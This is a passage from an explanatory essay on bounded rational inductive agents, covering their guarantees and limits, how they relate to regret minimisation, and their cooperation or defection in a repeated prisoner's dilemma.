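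If the agent drops the promises and follows whichever hypothesis has earned the most per test, it can end up following a bad one, because it may test different hypotheses on different rounds. Suppose the agent sometimes chooses between 0.2 and 0.4 and sometimes between 0.6 and 0.9, and receives the number it picks. If it tests "take the larger number" only on the first pair and "take the smaller number" only on the second, the good rule earns 0.4 per test and the bad rule earns 0.6. With promises, the good rule can promise 0.4 on the first pair and 0.9 on the second and keep both promises, so the agent has to match it on both pairs.

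### Betting on distant digits of π

The method also applies to facts that are fixed but too hard to compute. Suppose that in round t, the agent chooses between a known sum x and a bet that pays the digit in position 2^t of π written in binary, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory offers no guidance beyond calculating the digit. If the agent can't do that in the time available, and no shortcut predicts the digits better than chance, it should take the bet when x is below ½ and the sum when x is above ½.

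Two kinds of hypothesis lead a BRIA to do this. The first recommends the known sum and promises x, which it always delivers, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. The second recommends the bet and promises slightly less than ½, such as 0.49. If the agent's choice of test rounds is unrelated to the digits, the tests pay ½ on average, so the hypothesis's record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent therefore can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, or a similar one that promises any other amount below ½.

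In the long run, the agent's estimate must be at least the larger of x and ½, and its average reward must match its average estimate. If x alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, the larger of x and ½ averages 0.6. Always taking the known sum earns an average of 0.5, and so does always taking the bet. To earn 0.6, the agent must take the bet when x is 0.7 and the known sum when x is 0.3.

Oesterheld and colleagues generalise the two halves of this argument into theorems:

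- **Guaranteed options.** If an efficient program can identify, in every round, an option that pays at least some amount, a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts.
- **Unpredictable payoffs.** The same is true of an option's average payoff if the payoffs are algorithmically random for the agent. This means that no efficient rule can select rounds in advance in which the payoffs have a different average.

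The first theorem implies that a BRIA won't steadily lose money to someone like the seller of the boxes. Refusing to buy costs nothing, so the agent must at least break even in the long run, and to do that it must refuse nearly every time. A BRIA also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor never errs. In simple cases like these it agrees with evidential decision theory, although it doesn't calculate conditional probabilities.

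The second theorem covers the bet on a hash function that misled a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction. Suppose a hypothesis recommends the risky action and promises 0.89, just under the action's average payoff. Because the action pays more on average than the hypothesis promises, the agent has to follow the hypothesis or do as well, even if the hypothesis can't predict the secret behind the hash.

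A BRIA needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it considers. If it had the same time limit, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, although it would keep promising more. No BRIA's guarantees can therefore cover every program.

The guarantees can also take extremely long to have any effect. With an allowance of 1/(n i²), the tenth hypothesis needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to accumulate half a point. If the allowance shrinks only with the square root of n, it needs fewer than 700 rounds, but the limit on the agent's overestimation in 10,000 rounds rises from about 16 points to about 330. Like the logical induction criterion, the definition of a BRIA allows any behaviour during the first million rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory of this kind could determine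 the odds at which somebody should bet today on a single unproved conjecture.

### When less regret means less reward

Learning theorists usually judge such agents by regret. In the game with the safe and risky options, every deterministic agent has a regret of ½ per round, because whichever option it takes, the other would have paid ½ more. An agent whose random choices the environment can't predict can bring its average regret down to zero, as multiplicative weights does in the forced-guess game.

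Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise in practice. To predict what such an agent will do, an opponent would have to know its program, the exact state of its random number generator, and perhaps everything its camera has seen. But they object to making randomisation a requirement of rationality, because an agent might be unable to randomise and would still have to choose.

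In another example, minimising regret is harmful even if the agent can randomise. A predictor knows the probability p that the agent chooses option 1. Option 1 pays ¼ + p/2, and option 2 always pays p/4 more than option 1. The agent's average reward is therefore ¼ + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4, and its regret compared with always taking option 2 is p²/4.

| Probability of option 1 | Average reward | Regret |
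|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent with no regret always takes option 2 and earns a third of what it could. Regret counts the p/4 that the agent gave up by taking option 1, but not the larger payoff that both options offered because the predictor expected it to take option 1. Tit-for-tat created a similar gap between ordinary regret and policy regret, but that opponent reacted to earlier moves, while this predictor acts first. A BRIA that chooses deterministically does better. It earns 0.75 whenever it takes option 1, so a hypothesis that predicts this payoff for option 1 is always correct.

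Causal decision theorists would reject the example, since option 2 pays more whatever the predictor has done. The example therefore can't persuade someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it shows that low regret and high reward can require opposite choices even in a single round.

A BRIA can toss a coin to decide which of the two boxes to buy, provided this is among its options. If the seller can't foresee or punish the toss, this option gains at least 50 cents on average. Once the payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem on random payoffs implies that the agent does at least as well in the long run.

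### Two agents that test each other's promises

If two BRIAs play a game against each other, each must average at least its maximin payoff in the long run. This is the most a player can guarantee with a fixed choice, whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, it is 1 point per round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it.

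Two bounded rational inductive agents (BRIAs) playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate nearly all the time and earn almost 3 points each per round. This is surprising, because a BRIA tries to maximise only its reward in the current round, and defecting always earns more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The proof works by making both agents test defection in the same rounds. Suppose both agents cooperate in 90 per cent of rounds and estimate their reward at 2.5 points. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 4, the agent has to test it, because 4 exceeds the estimate. But the other player also defects in the test rounds, so each test earns 1 point, 3 fewer than predicted, and the hypothesis's record falls by that amount. Defecting would have earned 5 points in most other rounds, but neither agent tests it then.

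The freedom to choose when to test makes cooperation possible, but it also allows much worse outcomes. Two BRIAs could defect in nearly every round. Or one could defect in 60 per cent of rounds while the other always cooperates, which gives them 4.2 and 1.2 points respectively. The theorem guarantees that suitable agents exist for each pattern, but it doesn't determine which pattern two agents built by the auction would reach. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether such agents' play would converge to an equilibrium.

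A BRIA can cooperate with its counterpart, but it will defect against tit-for-tat. A hypothesis can recommend defecting in every round, promising 5 points if the agent cooperated in the previous round and 1 if it defected. The hypothesis keeps both promises, so the agent has to do as well in each situation, which it can do only by defecting nearly every time. The criterion counts only the reward from the current round, not the points that defecting loses in the next one. For the same reason, a BRIA does not solve Garrabrant's problem with the hidden bit. After the agent sees a 0, a hypothesis that recommends 10 always keeps its promise of a slightly higher reward.

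In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld said that an agent can respond very well to its surroundings and still end up in a bad equilibrium. Filan suggested that capable agents could talk and set up ways to enforce an agreement. Oesterheld mostly agreed, but pointed out that enforcement adds equilibria to the prisoner's dilemma, which otherwise has only one. In a symmetric game, the players can settle on the outcome that treats them alike, but in an asymmetric game they may still disagree about which agreement to enforce.
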